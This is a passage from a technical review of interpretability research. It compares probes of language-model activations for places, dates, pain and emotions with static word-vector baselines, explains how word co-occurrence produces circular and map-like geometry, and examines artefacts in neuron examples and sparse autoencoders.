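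The comparison with entity vectors favours the baseline in two ways. Someone has already matched each name to the right article, whereas a language model has to work out from the name alone which place it refers to. The vectors and the place names also both come from Wikipedia. Barenholtz acknowledges both advantages and calls the result an existence proof rather than a fair contest. It shows that fixed associations are enough to produce most of the probe's performance once the right entity is known, but Llama-2 may get its performance in a different way.

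When Barenholtz averaged the language models' own input vectors over all the tokens in a name, R² fell to between 0.52 and 0.60 for both models, about the level of the static vectors. The models' advantage therefore comes from the layers above the input, as it did on a smaller scale in Pythia-160M.

Some of the words behind the baseline's success are surprising. In its vectors, which are built from counts of neighbouring words, the names of eastern places are close to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and those of western places are close to the names of American universities such as Purdue. A probe can therefore reach a true conclusion through a data artefact. Delhi's longitude is genuine structure, but the spelling "organising" reflects how people who write about Delhi in English tend to spell. A probe that relied on spelling would still score well, and no one could tell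 from the score that it had done so.

The baseline tests the claim that recovering the map requires more than word associations. It doesn't decide whether the map is genuine, since the locations of the places don't depend on how a model learned about them.

### How country membership produces a high R²

Six towns are enough to show why an R² of 0.9 might not indicate a detailed map. To the nearest degree, Stavanger, Trondheim and Tromsø in Norway have latitudes of 59, 63 and 70, averaging 64. Mombasa, Nairobi and Marsabit in Kenya have latitudes of −4, −1 and 2, averaging −1. The average of all six is 31.5.

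Now take a predictor that knows which country a town is in and nothing else, and predicts the national average each time. Its squared errors are 25 + 1 + 36 for the Norwegian towns and 9 + 0 + 9 for the Kenyan ones, a total of 80. Each national average is 32.5 degrees from the overall average, so the squared distances of the six towns from the overall average add up to

6 × 32.5² + 80 = 6,417.5.

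The R² is therefore

1 − 80 / 6,417.5 ≈ 0.99.

This predictor assigns Stavanger and Tromsø the same latitude, although they are over 1,000 km apart, and it gives no way to tell which of two Kenyan towns is further north.

The same thing happens with the real places. Barenholtz built an oracle that receives the true country of each place and predicts the average position of that country's training places. It reached an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than Llama-2's, although it cannot order places within a country. Replacing each of Llama-2's predictions with the average of its predictions for the true country raised its R² from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. By this measure, the local detail in Llama-2's predictions made them less accurate overall. Year of death is a more extreme case, because an oracle given only the century scores 1.00 after rounding,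 and no representation ordered people well within their centuries.

An oracle of this kind is given the correct country and Llama-2 is not, so the oracle alone is not a rival explanation. But it does show that R² barely distinguishes a map from a list of countries. The correlations within countries are a better guide. Llama-2's are low, at 0.36 and 0.24, but clearly higher than those of any static vectors.

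Those low correlations are partly due to the probe. Ridge regression minimises the total squared error, nearly all of which lies between countries, so capturing finer differences does little to reduce it. Barenholtz also removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear formula could predict from the country, and fitted a new probe to what was left. The overall R² fell to 0.01 or less, as expected, but the correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing what word vectors could predict lowered these correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore contains more local geography than the standard probe recovers, and much of it is not linearly predictable from averaged word vectors. This weakens Barenholtz's summary that every representation orders places poorly within countries, and it is probably the best evidence in the study that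 Llama-2 represents more than which country a place is in.

The final test withheld each of five continents in turn. Every representation gave worse predictions than the average of the true coordinates would have. Llama-2's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, while the entity vectors scored −0.03 and −0.68. With the Americas withheld, Llama-2's typical error in longitude was about 152 degrees, nearly halfway around the world.

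Barenholtz takes this as a sign that the decoded maps do not generalise. But the test is also very difficult for a linear probe. Without the Americas, the training data contain very few places far west of Greenwich, so the probe has to extrapolate across an ocean. A model could have a good internal layout of the world and still fail because the probe had learned the wrong conversion into degrees. Gurnee and Tegmark's withheld countries usually had neighbours in the training data, which may be why their probes did better. When Barenholtz withheld periods of history instead of continents, Llama-2 and Pythia scored 0.19 and 0.11, while all the static vectors in the comparison scored below zero, so the language models generalised better than the static vectors but still poorly.

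### Pain and emotion

Barenholtz applied the same baseline to two claims from 2026 about states that seem more inward than geography. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a representation of pain in 25 open models. Their main set had 200 short sentences, each ending in "I feel:". Half described physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain. The other half, the controls, described fear, other negative emotions, bad events, harmless bodily sensations and neutral facts. The pain direction is the average activation for the painful sentences minus the average for the controls, after removing the directions in which the controls vary most. Each sentence is scored by its position along this direction. On held-out sentences, these scores separated pain from controls with an AUC between 0.91 and 1.00 in every model.

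Barenholtz got 0.85 to 0.88 using averaged word vectors in place of activations. An earlier review by others had tried keyword-based classifiers, which scored at most 0.73, and had concluded that vocabulary could not explain the result. Keywords were evidently too weak a baseline. A list of fear words would not include "footsteps", but the word's vector may still be closer to fear than to grief.

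The claim that pain is distinct from fear held up less well. The pain and fear directions originally had a cosine similarity of only 0.12, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But the pain direction comes from subtracting controls that include the fear sentences, which pushes the two directions apart. Tagliabue and colleagues showed this by building both directions against neutral sentences, which raised the similarity to 0.58. The same change raised it from 0.05 to 0.61 in one set of averaged word vectors, so neither the overlap nor the apparent distinctness is peculiar to language models.

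The language models still did better on several tests. All 25 separated pain from intense positive experiences, while the word vectors did so only weakly, with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.71. The pain direction also overlapped more with sadness in the language models (0.38) than in the word vectors (0.10 to 0.19).

Tagliabue and colleagues replied in a new version of their paper on 31 October 2026. They had also tested word vectors and got almost the same separation, which they say requires only telling apart the meanings of two sets of sentences. They consider tests that word vectors fail more important. In 420 short conversations, they compared harm aimed at the model, such as insults, with suffering that the user described. Harm to the model scored an average of 1.03 standard deviations higher on the pain direction across the language models. The four sets of word vectors gave differences between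 −0.44 and 0.30. Changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot", with similar changes to other insults, reduced the language models' average score from 0.58 to 0.12. Such edits would barely change an average of word vectors.

This is good evidence against the claim that averaged word vectors can reproduce the pain axis, but it does not show that the axis represents the model's own pain. Averaged word vectors ignore word order, so any system that tracks who is speaking to whom will beat them here. Tagliabue and colleagues also swapped the roles, so that the assistant insulted the user, and read the activations where the user was about to reply. The difference was almost as large as before. The axis therefore seems to depend more on who is about to speak than on the model's own identity, though Tagliabue and colleagues say their tests cannot separate these possibilities.

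The second claim concerns emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Barenholtz, Sofroniew and colleagues told Claude to write stories about characters who felt a particular emotion, without using the word for it or a synonym. They then computed a direction from the activations for these stories, which was supposed to reflect the concept rather than the word. They did not release the stories, so Barenholtz used 709 from an independent replication, in which a smaller model had followed the same instruction for 12 emotions.

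Averaged word vectors picked out each emotion with a mean AUC of 0.84 to 0.88 on new topics. They assigned 41% to 51% of stories to the correct emotion out of 12, while always choosing the most common emotion would have been right 11% of the time. Even directions made from the emotions' names alone were right for 28% to 33%. Banning the word "desperate" does not rule out an explanation in terms of vocabulary, because the other words in a story about a man who has lost his job and his wife and expects to be arrested can still indicate desperation. It is unknown how much better Claude would do on the same stories, so this comparison, unlike the one for places, does not measure the language model's advantage.

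Both groups also reported that altering activations along these directions changes what the models do. This can't be tested with word vectors, because there is no running model to alter, and Barenholtz sets such findings aside. These findings are the natural reply to any decoding baseline, although interventions on activations have their own confounds. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, re-examined four kinds of parallels claimed between language models and brains, using 17 models. With interventions of comparable strength, steering a model along a concept's direction worked at every model size, but the other results were mixed. They concluded that the field has plenty of phenomena but too few adequate controls.

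The largest language model in Barenholtz's comparison has 7 billion parameters and dates from 2023, so the same gaps may not hold for current models. The baseline is easy to run because it needs only the stimuli and a file of word vectors. Barenholtz recommends that anyone who reports a probe result also report the score of static vectors on the same items, and say whether the model's advantage is a finer version of the same sorting or a different kind of structure.

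## How word co-occurrence produces circles, timelines and maps

Static word vectors are built only from counts of which words appear near each other, yet a probe can predict latitudes and dates from them. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, showed mathematically how such counts produce maps and timelines. Their theory also explains the circle of months that had already been found in language models. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found it by searching GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In certain two-dimensional planes of the activations, the months and the days of the week each formed a ring in calendar order.

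### From counts to coordinates

Let P_i be the share of words in the corpus that are word i, and P_ij the share of nearby word pairs that consist of i and j. If two words had nothing to do with each other, P_ij would equal P_i × P_j. Karkada and colleagues measure the departure from this with

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)].

An entry of zero means the two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and a positive entry means they appear together more often. For a pair that appears together at 1.5 times the chance rate, M is 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.40. Pointwise mutual information, an older measure of association, is log(P_ij / P_i P_j), which gives log 1.5 ≈ 0.41 for the same pair. The two measures differ noticeably only for strong associations. At ten times the chance rate, M is 1.64 and pointwise mutual information is 2.30. M can never exceed 2.

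Word2vec, a popular method for learning static word embeddings, in effect looks for vectors whose inner products match the entries of M. With 25,000 words and only 1,000 dimensions it can't match them all, and the best compromise uses the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector assigns one number to each word in such a way that multiplying the whole list by M only rescales it, by a factor called the eigenvalue. If φ_n is the nth eigenvector and λ_n its eigenvalue, the nth coordinate of word i is

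φ_n(i) × √|λ_n|.

Patterns with large eigenvalues spread the words furthest apart, and an embedding with few dimensions keeps only these patterns. Finding the leading eigenvectors of M is therefore enough to predict an embedding's shape.

### Why the months form a circle

Karkada and colleagues assume that how strongly two months are associated depends only on the interval between them, a property they call translation symmetry. Under this assumption, January is as closely tied to February as November is to December. Real text comes close to this. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) measured the association between each pair of months in a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, then replaced each value with the average for all pairs separated by the same interval. The averages reproduced the original values with an R² of 0.87.

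Now write C(d) for the association between months d apart, and take a wave that rises and falls once a year, with the value cos(2πm/12) in month m. Multiplying this wave by the months' part of M gives, for month m,

Σ C(d) cos(2π(m + d)/12) = [Σ C(d) cos(2πd/12)] × cos(2πm/12),

where the sums run over all twelve intervals. The sine terms cancel because looking forward d months gives the same association as looking back d months. The bracket is the same number for every month, so the wave is an eigenvector. The same calculation works for sin(2πm/12), with the same eigenvalue. Each month therefore gets two coordinates, a cosine and a sine of equal size, and plotting one against the other gives a circle.

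Waves with two, three or more cycles a year are also eigenvectors. Which of them dominates depends on how quickly the association fades. Karkada and colleagues found that it fades roughly exponentially. They let the year run from −1 to 1 and used exp(−distance/σ), adding the contributions of earlier and later years because January is also close to the previous December. The parameter σ sets how far the association reaches, with σ = 1 corresponding to six months. The amplitude of the wave with n cycles is then

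a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k_n²)), with k_n = πn.

Taking σ = 1 as an illustration,

a_1 = √(2 / (1 + π²)) ≈ 0.43 and a_2 = √(2 / (1 + 4π²)) ≈ 0.22.

This formula strictly applies to a very large number of evenly spaced dates, but the exact version for twelve months gives 0.43 and 0.23, so the approximation is close. Variance is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so the yearly circle accounts for about 61% of the variance among the months and the twice-yearly wave for 17%. A two-dimensional plot therefore shows a ring. A third dimension adds the twice-yearly wave, whose two rises and falls bend the ring into a saddle shape that researchers have named after the Pringle crisp.

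### Years and places

As with months, the association between two years fades roughly exponentially with the time between them. But years don't wrap around, so the waves no longer fit a whole number of cycles. With σ = 1, the theory gives k_1 ≈ 2.03 and k_2 ≈ 3.29, with amplitudes of about 0.63 and 0.41. The slower wave is close to a ramp from the earliest year to the latest, and the next is an arch, low at both ends and high in the middle. Plotting the ramp against the arch gives a horseshoe, and the faster waves add the ripples that others had noticed in language models' representations of years and numbers.

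Places need two dimensions and are unevenly spaced, so there is no simple formula for the eigenvectors. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues built a matrix in which the association between two states fades with the distance between their centres, and computed its eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the country. Similar patterns appeared in word embeddings and in two of Google's open models, the language model Gemma 2 2B and the text-embedding model EmbeddingGemma. This is weaker evidence than the circle of months, because the researchers chose the rate of fading by eye and also compared the maps by eye.

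The waves also explain why a linear probe can recover a date or a latitude. Latitude increases steadily from south to north, and a weighted sum of enough waves can approximate that increase. The slow waves supply the rough position and the fast ones the detail. On a two-dimensional map, the theory's bound on the squared error shrinks as 1/√r, where r is the number of dimensions the probe can use, so halving the bound takes about four times as many dimensions. This may partly explain why probes place cities in the right country far more reliably than they order them within it.

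### How well the predictions fit

For their main tests, Karkada and colleagues computed word embeddings from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia and recorded Gemma's activations for months and years. The predicted circle and horseshoe closely resemble the shapes in both the embeddings and the activations. The theory correctly predicts the number of cycles and the relative sizes of the waves, but usually not their absolute size. Its simple version assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but about half of M's actual eigenvalues are negative. Storan and colleagues measured the fit for their own embeddings of the months. After rotating each plane to line up with the prediction, they found an average cosine similarity of 0.96 across the first four dimensions, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the months' labels.

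Some departures from the theory have identifiable causes in the training text or in how the model splits it into tokens. Among the word embeddings, May sits off the circle because "may" is also a verb, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the plane of the circle. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which they attribute to the number of Wikipedia articles about those years. These kinks look like a data artefact in an otherwise genuine curve. Gemma splits years into digits, so its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are similar. The strongest pattern in its activations for US states separated names that take two tokens, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest. Karkada and colleagues recognised this and omitted the pattern from their maps, but someone who expected geography could easily have mistaken these names for a region.

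The geometry depends on the number of dimensions available to the network as well as on the corpus. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders, networks that squeeze their input through a small number of dimensions and then reconstruct it. In one experiment, the input was twelve artificial features, correlated in a cycle like the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. On the same data, it put them in opposite pairs with six to ten dimensions and gave each its own direction with twelve. A circle appears when the network has to compress, because related features can then share dimensions. When Prieto and colleagues compressed records of which of 10,000 words appeared in passages of Wikipedia, the months again formed a circle, with "Christmas" near December.

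### Erasing the links between months

If the circle came only from passages that mention two months, erasing the links between months should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. In practice they edited the matrix, setting P_ij to P_i P_j for every pair of months, which made M zero for those pairs. Deleting the sentences would have been a harsher test because it would also have removed links between months and other words, such as "ski" in a sentence about a ski season that lasts from December to March.

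With the block erased, they computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for the 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products of their vectors closely matched the erased associations. The limited number of dimensions is essential, because in the simplified theory, embeddings with as many dimensions as words would just reproduce the zeros in the erased block.

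The explanation is that many other words vary with the season. "Ski" appears more with December than with August, and "beach" the other way round. Suppose that t is the time of year and that each word i has a favourite season t_i. Its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P_i [1 + g(t − t_i)],

where g is highest at zero and averages out to zero over the year. If season is the only thing that connects the words, averaging over the year gives

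P_ij = P_i P_j [1 + K(t_i − t_j)],

where K measures how much the two words' seasons overlap. Translation symmetry is then a consequence of the hidden variable t and no longer a separate assumption, and it covers every seasonal word. The eigenvalue of the yearly wave grows in proportion to the number of such words. The erased block has only 144 entries, however large the vocabulary is, so it barely disturbs the wave.

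Karkada and colleagues checked this by keeping only the twelve months and a few helper words, again with the links between months erased. Ten seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. At least in the larger versions of this test, they chose the seasonal words because their vectors were strongly related to those of the months, which makes success less surprising. But randomly chosen helper words also reduced the error as their number grew, though more slowly.

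Word analogies are similarly robust. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) found that zeroing the co-occurrences of all word pairs with a given relation only slightly reduced the accuracy of analogies based on that relation, such as king − man + woman ≈ queen.

The circle's survival after the deletion shows that the corpus contains the order of the months many times over, but not that real seasons are the reason. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to memorise which points of an artificial graph are neighbours. The learned vectors also reflected the distances between points that had never appeared together. These graphs had no equivalent of a season, so indirect links were enough to produce the geometry. The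 evidence for seasons is instead the contrast between seasonal words and number words, along with the common knowledge that people ski when there is snow. Nobody retrained a language model for the deletion test, so it is unknown whether Gemma's circle would survive it.

### Hierarchies of concepts

Karkada and colleagues did not explain one common structure, the arrangement of concepts into broader and narrower kinds. Nava and Wyart studied it in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (May 2026). They used WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, with "owl" under "bird" and "bird" under "animal". They found that the association M between two words decreases roughly exponentially with the number of steps between them in this hierarchy.

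A simplified example with four words shows what follows. Let each word have an association of 1 with itself, let bird and fish have 0.4 with each other, let flower and tree also have 0.4, and let every animal have 0.1 with every plant. Swapping bird with fish, or all animals with all plants, leaves this matrix unchanged, so its eigenvectors can only be uniform or opposite across each division. They are:

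| Pattern (bird, fish, flower, tree) | What it separates | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | nothing | 1 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.6 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | animals from plants | 1 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 1.2 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | bird from fish | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | flower from tree | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 |

The broad division has a larger eigenvalue than the narrow ones whenever words of the same kind are more closely associated than words of different kinds. Nava and Wyart proved a general version of this for branching trees of any depth. They also sampled up to 5,000 small trees under each of many WordNet headings. The leading patterns in word embeddings, and in the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to choose its next word, matched the predicted patterns much better than when the labels were shuffled. To keep the test clean, they used only words with a single sense among the candidates and trees that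 split in two at every step, so less regular parts of the vocabulary remain untested.

Nava and Wyart also reconsidered a finding by Park and colleagues that the step from a general concept to a narrower one, such as from animal to bird, is nearly at right angles to the general concept's own direction. Park and colleagues had explained this by its usefulness, since a model could then change a representation from bird to fish without making it any less that of an animal. Nava and Wyart found nearly the same right angles in vectors computed from the exponential formula alone, and they conclude that the organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". The claim that function doesn't drive it goes further than the evidence. Co-occurrence is enough to produce the pattern in simple embeddings, but the theory doesn't cover how a transformer trains, and usefulness could still reinforce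 the pattern there.

### Corpus statistics and the world behind them

If counts of word pairs are enough to produce a circle or a map, then finding one in a language model does not prove that the model has learned anything further about the world. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) sets a formal condition: a world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function could recover it directly from the input data. The paper gives word co-occurrence as its first example of a trivial case, and says that more work is needed before the maps in Gurnee and Tegmark can count as learned. The symmetry theory adds a mechanism to Barenholtz's argument from word vectors.

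The circle reflects the real cycle of the year and is not a data artefact. The counts are symmetrical because snow, harvests and school terms return at the same time each year, and people write about them when they do. Diaries, sales records and weather reports would very probably yield the same ring. The circle can therefore be genuine structure and still be poor evidence that a model understands the calendar.

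Details attached to the circle may depend more on the corpus than the circle itself does. Skiing is associated with December in English Wikipedia, but in a corpus written in New Zealand it would presumably be associated with July, and the months would still form a circle. The choice of corpus also matters in one experiment by Storan and colleagues, who recovered the positions of celestial objects from four astronomy books, with an average cosine similarity of 0.55 between the recovered and true positions. They chose the books because they were star guides, which naturally mention neighbouring objects together. However, related patterns also appeared in five of seven large language models, whose training text was far broader, so the choice of books can't be the whole explanation.

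Showing that a model has learned more than pair counts would require a result that pair counts can't explain. A modest example is that Gemma's representation of "May" is off the circle when the word appears alone, but moves towards its proper place after the words "The month of the year is", which a fixed vector can't do. A more demanding test would be to train a model on text in which pair counts suggest one order of the months and explicit statements give another, and see which order it follows. The seasonal words would have to change along with the pairs of months, because the deletion experiment shows that changing the pairs alone would not be enough.

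Another test is whether the model uses the circle. A natural way to find the month six months after August is to go halfway round it. Engels and colleagues concluded from interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B that these models do use their circles for such questions. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a different method in Llama-3.1-8B. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activations from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model output "February" about as reliably as it answers ordinary questions of this kind. When they copied in the other direction, the model completed a sum with 14, or sometimes 114, but never with a month. Across all the month questions they tried, copying in this direction produced the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60%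 of the time.

The timing also counts against a rotation. The model has combined the month and the interval by layer 18, but probes found no reliable circle at the position where it produces the answer until layers 22 to 25. The circle is present much earlier at the word "August". This may explain the disagreement, because altering the circle there would change the starting month, and therefore the answer, even if the model does the sum with ordinary numbers.

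## Patterns created by the analysis itself

The circle of months comes from the training text, but other patterns come instead from the sentences a researcher runs through a finished model, or from the tool that sorts the resulting activations. The same model can therefore appear to contain different things when either changes.

### One neuron, three meanings

A common way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run thousands of sentences through the model and read the few that activate the neuron most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on the final layer of BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. Among 164,246 Quora questions, those that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia sentences, the same neuron's top examples described historical events and began with a date. In online novels, they described characters pulling out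 a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

Many other neurons behaved the same way. Annotators read sentences in sets of ten, without knowing whether a set contained top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and in 14% of the random sets. Across the four datasets in the study, neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each. Random directions in the space of activations, which nobody would expect to mean anything, produced patterns in 82% of sets.

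A neuron's activation is only one coordinate of the point that represents a sentence, and very different points can share a coordinate. Suppose a model had two neurons and placed questions about songs at (0.9, 5), questions about cooking at (0.3, 5), dated events at (0.9, −5) and descriptions of villages at (0.3, −5). On Quora, the first neuron's top examples would be questions about songs, and on Wikipedia they would be dated events. Both groups activate the neuron at 0.9, although their points are ten units apart.

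Each of the four datasets occupies its own region of BERT's representation space, and a linear classifier can identify which dataset a sentence came from with high accuracy. Similar sentences also lie close together, so the ten sentences at the edge of a region tend to share a topic whatever the neuron does. Some annotators also saw patterns much more readily than others. Anyone who saw only the Quora examples might have searched BERT's training data for an excess of questions about songs, even though the pattern came from the test sentences.

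Some of BERT's directions keep their meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Five numbers in random order do this 2/5! ≈ 1.7% of the time. In any single dataset, between 23% and 30% of the combinations of neuron and word showed this pattern. In all four datasets, 1.9% did, whereas chance would produce this in fewer than one in ten million combinations if the datasets were independent.

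The obvious remedy is a more varied viewing dataset, meaning the text from which the examples come. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used the Pile, a large collection of many smaller datasets, and drew each set of examples from at least two of them. According to the paper, the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest activations all came from one kind of text.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

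Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, the tool that found the circle of months, partly because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. For an activation vector h, an autoencoder computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The vector z has one entry for each feature in the dictionary, and σ sets negative entries to zero. Column i of W_dec is the direction that feature i contributes to the reconstruction ĥ. The dictionary is much larger than the vector it describes, with 16,384 features for GPT-2's 768 coordinates in one typical case. Training minimises the average of

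‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ z_i

over many activations. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises active features, and α sets the balance between them. A popular alternative called TopK drops the second term and keeps only the k largest entries of z.

This loss does not reward features for being meaningful or for being used by the model. After training, a language model reads passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a description of it. A language model then uses the description to predict which other passages activate the feature, and the accuracy of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score. Because the descriptions are based on top examples, they can produce the same illusion found with neurons in BERT.

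A low loss does not guarantee that an autoencoder has found the right features either. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial 100-dimensional activations, each combining about 20 of 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

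### Autoencoders on random networks

Nobody knows the true features in real activations, so researchers look for cases where there should be little to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on activations from Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and from copies with random parameters. The interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and differed more in the smallest.

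A control experiment suggests that these scores depend on each token having a fixed vector. When the team gave a token a new random vector each time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance. An autoencoder can learn a feature for a single token if the token's vector is fixed, and such a feature is easy to describe. The descriptions can still be wrong. One feature in a random network responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and a firm called Stark Raving Solutions, but the language model described it as nouns for "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something".

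The score also did not reflect a real difference between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random ones. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions. The team therefore claims only that a high average score cannot show that autoencoders learn something from trained models, not that they learn nothing.

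Other measures separate trained from untrained networks more clearly. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compared published autoencoders for a trained and a random copy of the small model SmolLM2-135M. By one measure, the features spanned the space more unevenly in the trained copy in all ten layers, although this is only one pair of models. *The Signs Were Always There* looks for features without an autoencoder. When it searched three untrained networks without labelled examples, it found only one feature, which responded to "widely", "itched" and "installed".

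Korznikov and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping a trained network and making the autoencoder partly random. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for identifying a concept, such as a person's profession, from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for using features to edit facts.

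The 0.8 limit is looser than it sounds. A direction that has a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a similarity of

√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6

with any direction at right angles to that point. The activations in this experiment, from Gemma 2 2B, have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A feature can therefore learn a good deal without breaking the limit. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one design, and the editing score from about 0.73 to about 0.6 in another. Identifying concepts hardly suffered, probably because a dictionary of 73,728 random directions will contain a passable match for most concepts. Korznikov and colleagues present all this as a criticism of the scores and not of autoencoders in general.

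The scores are also noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, evaluated one autoencoder on one layer of a Gemma model five times, with different seeds. The standard deviation of one benchmark was 23% of its mean. At some settings, autoencoders scored lower on two benchmarks the longer they trained. Interpretability scores were steadier, and a difference of more than about 0.016 was reliable, so the gain from 0.87 to 0.90 from learning the directions freely is probably real, but small.

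### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, with different seeds for their starting parameters. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two autoencoders to maximise average similarity, once using the encoder's weights and once using the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. The two autoencoders shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with autoencoders of about 131,000 features, the figure was 30%.

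When autoencoders were trained with nine different seeds, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each run, only 0.58⁸ ≈ 1.3% would be absent from all eight. Some features must therefore reappear in almost every run and others in almost none.

A convincing description does not show whether a feature reflects genuine structure or was created by the analysis. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had an interpretability score of 0.865, but its similarity to its partner in the other autoencoder was only 0.10.

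*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the split with 96 seeds on GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to fragments of spelling, and 38.9% of their descriptions contained the word "substring", compared with 11.3% for stable features.

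Even the unstable features had some structure, because in every run they lay in much the same lower-dimensional subspace. Different runs can find the same subspace but divide it into features along different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data, but they do not claim that it explains every unstable feature. When they repeated the analysis on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, although interpretability scores could still be high. Stability therefore revealed a difference between the trained and untrained models that interpretability scores could miss.

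Stability also depends on the autoencoder's design. In the same study, only 0.3% of features were unstable in a version with the penalty term, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK version. Longer training helped TopK only up to a point, and about 8% of its features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should prioritize consistency, and they reached a consistency of 0.80 with TopK autoencoders by choosing the architecture carefully. That figure is not comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 30% and 42%, because it is an average over matched features and theirs are shares of features above a threshold.

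Agreement between autoencoders is weaker evidence of genuine structure if they had the same starting point. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in its public Gemma Scope collection used the same random seed. They think this is probably why another team could match features between neighbouring layers.

### Changing the autoencoder's training text

An autoencoder learns from a model's activations on text that researchers choose. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two autoencoders for a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. One was trained on the Pile and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens. Both explained about 81% of the variance on the kind of text they were trained on. The chat autoencoder explained 74% on Pile text, and the Pile autoencoder explained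 75% on chat text.

The choice of text mattered much more for one concept, refusal. Subtracting the model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones gives a direction associated with refusing a request. The Pile autoencoder needed more than 32 features to reconstruct this direction better than the chat autoencoder did with one. A researcher who had only the Pile autoencoder might conclude that the model has no simple representation of refusal, when only the autoencoder lacks one. Harmful instructions are probably rare in the Pile, so an autoencoder trained on it gains little by devoting a feature to them.

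The text used to train the autoencoder even mattered more than the model that supplied the activations. An autoencoder trained on the base model's activations on chat data reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's own activations on the Pile. This evidence comes from one small model, with one autoencoder for each combination of model and dataset, so differences between random seeds could account for part of the result. The test also favours the chat data, because the test consists of instructions.

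### Repeating the analysis

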